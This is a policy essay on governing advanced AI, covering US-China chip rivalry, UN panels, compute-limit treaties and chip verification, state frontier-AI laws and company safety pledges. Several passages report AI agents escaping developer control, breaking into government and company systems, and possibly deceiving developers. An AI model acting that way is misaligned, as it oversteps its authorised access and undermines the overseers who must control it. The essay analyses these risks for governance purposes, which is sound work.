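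### Resentment of technological denial

A state that gives up a project under threat is likely to resent being forced to, as defeated powers have often resented the terms of a peace. The closest evidence is China's response to American chip controls. In March 2023, five months after the main controls began, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. In April 2024 he told President Biden that China would not sit back and watch if the United States kept trying to hold back Chinese technology.

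China also retaliated. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron and began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In 2024 it set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth about 47.5 billion dollars. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

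Anger does not explain all of this, because China created its first national chip fund in 2014, long before the main controls, and any government that depends on a rival for an essential product has good reason to make its own. In Richardson's model of an arms race, the controls could have increased both China's grievance and its reaction to American strength, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two effects apart.

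China might resent MAIM less than export controls, because the threat of sabotage would also restrain the United States. Much would depend on where the limit on AI development was set. A freeze at present levels would keep China behind, while a limit that neither country had reached would let it catch up. The United States would prefer the freeze. Hendrycks and colleagues also want Western countries to protect their advantage in chips, so China would probably face both export controls and the threat of sabotage. If China responds by making all its own chips, the United States will lose its mildest way of slowing a Chinese project and have to rely more on sabotage.

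## Artificial intelligence under international agreement

Liberal internationalists would have rival states write shared rules on which AI projects are too dangerous and let inspectors check that everyone follows them, whereas a state that relies on sabotage decides for itself. Liberal internationalist proposals differ mainly in what they would require of states. The mildest would have governments only share scientific findings. More demanding ones would have them warn each other of accidents, limit the training of large models, or build the most advanced systems together.

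### Shared science

Governments have made the most progress on shared science. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members do not represent their governments. Two are American and two are Chinese, although the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

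The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It reports no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and growing evidence that such systems sometimes violate their instructions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, added in a United Nations statement (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

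Findings like these can help in an assurance game. If American and Chinese scientists both accept them, each government has some reason to believe that the other also fears a disaster, though a weak one, because a government can ignore its own scientists.

The panel can do little more, because its mandate is to inform policy without recommending any, and it cannot demand a company's records or enter a laboratory. Its members also admit that evidence lags behind the technology, so governments that wait for proof may act too late. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments at the launch not to wait. He has no power to make them act sooner. The panel's first full report is due in 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also led, gives governments another shared account of the science but no additional power to act on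 it.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting could not adopt binding rules, and its main product was a summary by the two chairs. Three legal scholars compared the speeches in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars found very little in the speeches about how to stop AI from threatening peace. They thought governments were most likely to make real commitments on access to the technology.

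Officials who work on these meetings acknowledge their limits. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, who said that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable under current conditions. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi thought technical standards were a more practical place to start. Chinese institutions already lead much of this work, including an effort to build a common system for testing models. Agreed tests would help a later treaty because inspectors need to know what to measure, but whoever writes the tests has a large say in what counts as safe.

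### Incident warning

The best model for warning other countries of AI incidents comes from nuclear power. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, Soviet officials kept silent for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires states to report immediately any nuclear accident that could cause harm across a border, including its time, place and likely cause.

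A similar agreement on AI would have to define which events it covers. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into another country's computers. This is now plausible, since Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents have entered an Australian government site and several American ones. The developer's government would tell the other government which system was responsible, whether it was still running, and that nobody had ordered the attack.

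The last point matters most between rivals, who may mistake an accident for an act of war. If warnings prevented half of the false alarms in the earlier example of two powers watching each other, the chance of a needless attack within ten years would fall from 64 to 40 per cent.

A government has good reason to send an honest warning when its rival has already noticed the damage, but much less if the accident happened inside a secret laboratory, because a warning would reveal the project. So a channel of this kind would work worst for accidents in secret projects, which are the ones other states most need to hear about.

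### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about America.

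After a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue that would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents ended their summit without a formal agreement on AI.

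On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

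The two governments describe these results differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The new talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Human control | Humans take part in all military decisions, and AI may not act alone in major operations | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Chip controls | Necessary, and separate from the military understanding | Absent from the statement on the Shenzhen meeting, though Beijing had threatened countermeasures |

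Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account of the understanding on human control and the Chinese wording, which comes from the state news agency Xinhua. In the words Xinhua reported, Xi spoke of AI in general and did not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains anything that could restrain an army. Bessent's version is also unclear, because a rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its target, while a rule for "major military actions" might not. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

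Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower and clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither has offered the other a way to check it.

The incident channel is also unfinished. Since September the two sides have agreed in principle to explore how they would notify each other, but the channel's scope remains unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The armed forces have been more active. Chinese and American officers held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan on strategic stability. Global Times is a Chinese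 state newspaper, so this is Beijing's account.

The G20 summit of large economies has added nothing yet because it begins on 14 December 2026. It is expected to last two days, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet there again, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce. The United States has narrowed the summit's agenda and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. The summit is therefore more likely to produce a deal between Trump and Xi than a rule agreed by all the G20 governments.

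### Limits on training

None of these arrangements would slow a race. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon, drafted a treaty that would slow one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

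The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the proposed maximum to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anything like the present scale.

Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2022, would have to be kept in a registered and monitored site. A limit this low would make training outside those sites very slow. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so sixteen would need almost five years to reach the ban's threshold, while a data centre with 100,000 would need seven hours.

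Scher and colleagues also expect some states to stay out of the agreement. If a member or an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions at first and eventually with force. This resembles the threat of sabotage in mutual assured AI malfunction, but it would be based on the kind of published standard that Brundage wanted. As with the Baruch Plan, punishing a great power could still mean war.

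### Checking the limits

Inspectors would begin with the chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so sales records give a fair idea of how many chips exist and who bought them. Inspectors could compare these records with what they find in data centres. They would struggle most with chips that China makes for itself and with smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

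They would also look for undeclared data centres. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the substations and cooling plant, and grid operators know where the electricity goes. But a group of sixteen chips needs only about 22 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary office building. A state could split a large project among many small sites, though this would slow the work.

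In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for, which counting them does not reveal. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs. The inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record. If the developer had secretly diverted 1 per cent of its chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would miss the diverted chips if they were in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

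Checking a training run by repeating part of it may expose trade or military secrets. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple (2025) therefore proposed *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or FlexHEG, which would do some of the checking inside the machine.

1. Manufacturers would fit each AI chip with a second processor that monitored the instructions and data passing through it.
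2. They would seal both in an enclosure that disabled the chip if anyone opened it.
3. Governments would agree on a rule, such as a maximum number of operations for one model, and load it onto the second processor.
4. The processor would count the operations and stop the chip from exceeding the limit.
5. It would issue a signed certificate that the chip had followed the rule. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model or its data.

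The same equipment could prove that a developer had run an agreed safety test, or prevent a model from working outside approved sites. This would ease the problem of intrusive inspections that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control.

FlexHEG is still a research proposal, however, and the millions of chips already in use do not have it. A state with a good laboratory might learn to open the enclosure without triggering it. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to switch its chips off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a back door, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that they had one. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that any government could check it, but governments would also need to take apart random samples to confirm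 that the factory had followed it.

Even a perfect count would not capture improvements in algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If this continued for three years, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes about 2 × 10²⁵ today, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months to train it, which would give others time to respond. After three years of improvement at this rate, it would need less than a week.

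Scher and colleagues accept this problem and would ban research that makes training much more efficient. This ban would be the weakest part of the treaty, because a few people with a whiteboard can do such research. Interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and spying might uncover a large programme but could easily miss a small one. Forbidden research would also be hard to define in law. A limit on computation can therefore work for a few years, but it is unlikely to work indefinitely unless governments keep lowering the limit or learn how to make the systems safe.

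### Joint development

States that fear a rival will build AGI first could build it together. The usual models for this are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that Intelsat, a satellite network, is a closer parallel because AGI, like satellites, would be strategically important and have many commercial uses.

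Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Countries contributed money according to their expected use and received votes in proportion. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the votes. It could block any important decision, but to pass one it needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. Because this first agreement was temporary, the founders could start quickly and negotiate the remaining terms later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share of the vote at 40 per cent.

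The United States accepted less control because it gained partners, money and customers. Its allies accepted American leadership because they could not yet launch communications satellites themselves. When France and West Germany wanted to launch one of their own in the early 1970s, the American government agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. American rockets played roughly the role that advanced chips would play in a joint AI project.

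In an AI version of Intelsat, members would fund the data centres, share the income and vote on when to train a more powerful system. Each could place its own engineers inside the project, which makes verification much easier than it is between rivals. But a member that left might take a copy of the model, a risk Intelsat did not face with its satellites. The members would therefore have to store the model's weights so that no state could use them alone, for example by dividing the keys among themselves.

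The Soviet Union was not a founding member of Intelsat, and in 1971 it set up a rival network, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks could exist side by side without much danger. But if the United States and its allies built superintelligence and China built its own, they would still be in a race. An Intelsat for AI would solve this problem only if China joined, and the United States would then have to share its most valuable technology with its main rival.

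The five questions separate the designs quite sharply.

| | Shared science | Incident warning | Limits on training | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors and the UN | Each state, very little | Members, who also give up growth | Members, in proportion to their votes |
| Who verifies? | Nobody | Often the victim of the incident | Inspectors, spies and perhaps the chips | Members' own staff inside the project |
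| Who enforces? | Nobody | Nobody | Members, by sanctions or force | Whoever controls the chips |
| Who is bound? | Nobody | Both powers | Members, and outsiders under threat | Members |
| Who can leave? | Anyone | Either power | A member, but it still may not race | A member, without the model |

Shared science and incident warning require little enough that governments could accept them now, but they don't change any state's reasons for racing to develop AI. The other two designs would, but no great power has agreed to either.

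### A deliberate pace

Some people in the industry would settle for slower progress. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 both call for AI companies to advance at a deliberate pace. Amodei also proposed outside evaluators, which need no treaty, and Anthropic has committed to them on its own. But a company that slowed down would still need to know that its competitors were slowing down too, and confirming this for Chinese competitors requires governments.

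A limit on the pace of AI development would win support more easily than a ban because nobody would have to give up the technology. Suppose the largest training runs are growing fivefold every year, and governments agree to let them only double. Developers would then take more than four and a half years, instead of two, to reach a run 25 times as large as today's. That would give safety researchers more than two extra years. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and operations, as they would for a ban.

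The two powers would probably disagree about the form of the limit. If the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, and both double every year, they will have 300 units and 60 units after two years. The ratio stays at five to one, but the gap grows from 60 units to 240. A common ceiling of 75 units would stop the United States and let China catch up. The United States would therefore prefer a limit on the growth rate, and China would prefer a ceiling, even if both governments wanted to slow down and neither expected the other to cheat. They might compromise on a ceiling above the American level.

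### Opting out

Critics of AI agreements have plenty of evidence that powerful states will refuse to join. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement imposed no specific duties, yet the United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. Britain thus refused partly because it thought the statement too weak, which does not suggest that it opposes every agreement.

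Trump has been blunter, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and will not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The White House press pool heard "robust" where others heard "globalist", and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that he did not name any particular rule. The difference in wording matters a little because "robust" would rule out strict regulation from any source, while "globalist" seems aimed at international bodies.

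Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that after the summit Trump also spoke of joint guardrails and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and said that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and would slow down only if he feared that the winner might lose control of the AI.

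Supporters of an agreement reply that it does not need 193 members. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the leading computing power between them, so a bargain between the two would cover most of the danger at first. Mutual restraint therefore differs from cutting emissions, where Barrett's model predicts that most countries will stay outside a treaty and enjoy its benefits. Trump's hostility to global rules would not prevent such a bargain, since he likes to make deals with Xi himself.

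The reply is good but incomplete. If one dangerous project needed 1 per cent of the world's leading computing power, the remaining 10 per cent would be enough for ten of them. Washington and Beijing could discourage such projects by refusing to sell chips to the countries involved, but they would have to cooperate on export controls that they now use against each other. A personal bargain is also fragile, because a Chinese government that dismantled data centres in return for American restraint would be relying on a president whose term ends in January 2029.

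### Double standards

Governments have mostly kept their armed forces out of AI rules. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that states use only for military purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, leaves out national defence. The General Assembly confined the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue to non-military matters.

A military exemption that may be tolerable in a rule about hiring software would defeat the purpose of a limit on training, because a military laboratory could train the same dangerous model on the same chips. Recent developments are not encouraging. Seven weeks before the understanding about humans in military decisions, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plans need not conflict with the understanding, since a human can approve an attack that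 machines carry out, but a rival cannot tell from outside whether the human made a real decision.

The other inequality is between states that build advanced AI and states that do not. A limit on training would bind both, but American and Chinese companies would keep the best models that anyone was allowed to have. India called a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons "apartheid". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that many governments already feel dependent because chips, data centres and leading models are concentrated in two countries.

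Builders of AI could offer access to existing models and computing power in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian technology. Most speakers at the Global Dialogue already asked for access, so the two sides have something to trade. This bargain might be better than the nuclear one, since a hospital can use a model without learning how to train a more dangerous one. But it would depend on the builders keeping their promise, and they could withdraw access more easily than they could take back a reactor.

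### Brokers and inspectors

Countries that are neither superpowers nor poor could do more than wait for an offer. In the mid-1980s Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests with their own experts and instruments. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, welcomed the offer, but the Reagan administration did not accept it. The offer still addressed a real obstacle, because each superpower distrusted the other's inspectors more than it would have distrusted Swedish ones.

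Middle powers would have more leverage over AI than those six had over nuclear tests. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that chipmakers need, and Dutch and Japanese sales records would help inspectors estimate how many chips anyone could make. These countries could refuse to supply a state that expelled inspectors. A British government institute tests advanced models and runs the secretariat of the international safety report. Most other countries would start with much less. The UN panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the leading models.

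It will also be hard to find inspectors whom China would regard as neutral. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among nine partners that joined the United States in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it too. Brazil and Switzerland did not, and either could host an inspectorate, but neither makes the equipment that would give it leverage. An inspection team might need members from neutral states to win China's trust and members from supplier states to know what to count.

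## Artificial intelligence under dispersed and local control

Localists would give decisions about AI to the people affected by them, whereas treaties and inspectorates would leave those decisions to national governments. Kohr and Schumacher died before AI became a political issue, so their ideas apply to it mostly by analogy.

Three groups come closest to the localist position today. Residents want to decide whether companies may build data centres near their homes, and complain mainly about noise, water and electricity bills. State legislators want to write their own rules for AI companies. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His argument resembles Ostrom's case for polycentric governance. The link to localism is most direct among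 advocates of open models and decentralised defence, who argue that nobody should hold the most powerful AI alone.

### Towns and data centres

By October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that on 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40. Over the whole year, voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 measures, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

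Many of these limits are temporary. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a data centre is a lawful use of land, so a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, and towns instead pause construction while they write new rules. KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026) reports that Oklahoma City's pause on facilities that could use more than 75 megawatts lasts until the end of 2027, and that neighbouring Edmond's pause on all data centres lasts until the end of June. However, an Edmond council member said that no developer had approached the city. Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause in December.

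The localist argument works well for burdens that fall on residents. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study that found the extra energy costs of data centres in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households. A council can set limits on noise and water use that suit the neighbourhood.

Local limits have much less effect on a race between great powers. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so a company that meets resistance in one can try another. State law often protects projects that already have approval. A typical cap of 25 megawatts would still allow about 18,000 H100 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over five months. If enough towns refused to host data centres, they could slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

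### State laws on the most powerful models

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They impose the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The three laws aim to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They define a catastrophe as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause about a billion dollars of damage.

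A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The Californian text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk compares it with the New York and Illinois laws, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

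| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
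| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From January California will also have a scheme for independent bodies to assess AI systems, but the California State Senate describes it as voluntary.

These laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* takes to mean practically every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. A small town could not achieve this, because a company would give up its customers there before it changed its products.

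However, the laws mainly require disclosure and do not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. In California, a loss of control usually counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a military project could escape much of the law.

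California and Illinois bar their cities from regulating catastrophic risks from these models, even though both states want the federal government to let them regulate these risks. A city would find it hard to assess such a model anyway.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* advises that companies still have to obey the state laws until a court rules otherwise.

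Federal pressure has had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's bill, which resembled California's law, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI act, and in May the state replaced the act before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

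Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. He also noticed a shift towards child safety, consumer protection and data centres. Trump's order had listed child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states.

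The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, proposed letting stronger state laws stand and overriding only weaker ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Trump could still block the bill.

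Technology companies want one national standard because they would otherwise have to follow many rules, some of which conflict. Fiefia replies that Congress has failed to act, and that even a three-year freeze on state laws would be too long in a fast-moving field. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This sensibly applies Schumacher's rule about moving tasks upwards, and it removes the worst dangers of a race from local control.

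### Open models and decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the best-known case for decentralised defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His approach, which he called defensive acceleration or d/acc, was to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as better ventilation against infections, early detection of new diseases, and provably secure software. He observed that Switzerland's mountains had kept it free by making it hard to conquer, and hoped that technology could give everyone a similar advantage. His argument is closer to Jervis's about defence than to Kohr's about small cantons.

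Developers can also disperse power by publishing their models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, governments and other institutions with more computing power can keep criminals in check. Outsiders can look for faults that the developer missed, and the developer cannot cut off people who run the model on their own machines.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take the model back. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than 200 dollars. Publishing weights also does little to disperse the ability to train new models, so a town that ran an open model in its library would still depend on a large company for the next one.

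Releasing a model openly can also deprive defenders of a head start. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos at once instead of holding the model back, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day that defenders started fixing them. Defenders currently get some time because open models usually trail the leading ones by a few months.

Buterin would not rely on decentralised defence alone. In January 2025 he suggested that, if stronger measures proved necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, which could not approve one machine without approving them all. His emergency plan therefore depends on the kind of international institution that liberal internationalists want to build.

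### Twenty developers or five

More developers have more chances to cause a disaster. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing one within a given period, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer's risk, *p*, is 2 per cent, the combined risk is about 10 per cent with five developers and 33 per cent with twenty. For twenty developers to be as safe as five, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.5 per cent.

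The calculation assumes that the developers fail independently, that each one's risk stays the same however many there are, and that a disaster at any one of them harms everyone. If all twenty failed together because they used the same flawed method, the chance of a disaster would stay at 2 per cent, though the disaster might be harder to contain. If twenty small developers did only as much dangerous work as five large ones, each might have a risk of about 0.5 per cent, and the total risk would be about the same as with the five. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make each one less careful. If the risk rose to 4 per cent each, twenty developers would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

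The number of dangerous models is likely to grow even without a deliberate policy of dispersal. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If every model had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, 30 of them would bring the total to 45 per cent. (Successive models from one company are not really independent, since its engineers reuse methods and learn from mistakes.)

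Advocates of dispersal reply that a few developers could abuse their power. Suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent risk of an accident, and that with twenty developers nobody could seize power, because the others could always resist. Five developers would then be as dangerous overall as twenty only if there were about a 24 per cent chance that they would avoid accidents but produce a seizure of power. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability, but a person who thinks it is much lower should prefer five developers.

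Many developers can also learn from one another. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which shares the lessons with other pilots. If similar sharing cut each AI developer's risk of causing a disaster from 2 to 0.5 per cent, twenty developers would together pose about the same risk as five that shared nothing. However, nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone, and five developers could share lessons too.

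The state laws are not well suited to spreading such lessons quickly, so a developer could repeat a competitor's mistake before learning about it. California exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests, and its officials will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Illinois will start publishing its summaries in 2029.

### Promises made by companies

Dispersed control depends heavily on how responsibly each developer behaves. The fisheries in Gutiérrez and colleagues' study did best under respected local leaders. The closest test of such leadership in AI is whether companies keep their promises. The comparison is imperfect because the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company as residents can vote out a mayor.

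AI companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they began making to the White House in 2023. On average, the companies' public disclosures earned about half the available points, and only 17 per cent of the points for protecting model weights. Some companies may have better security than they disclose, but outsiders cannot rely on promises they cannot check.

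In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if a pause would let a less careful company win. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause.

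Dario Amodei led Anthropic before and after the change, so a promise can lapse even if the leader stays. A promise may be even less secure when leaders leave. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team researching how to control superintelligence. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

State law makes such promises partly enforceable. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

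### Pauses and a voluntary accord

AI companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and later said it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

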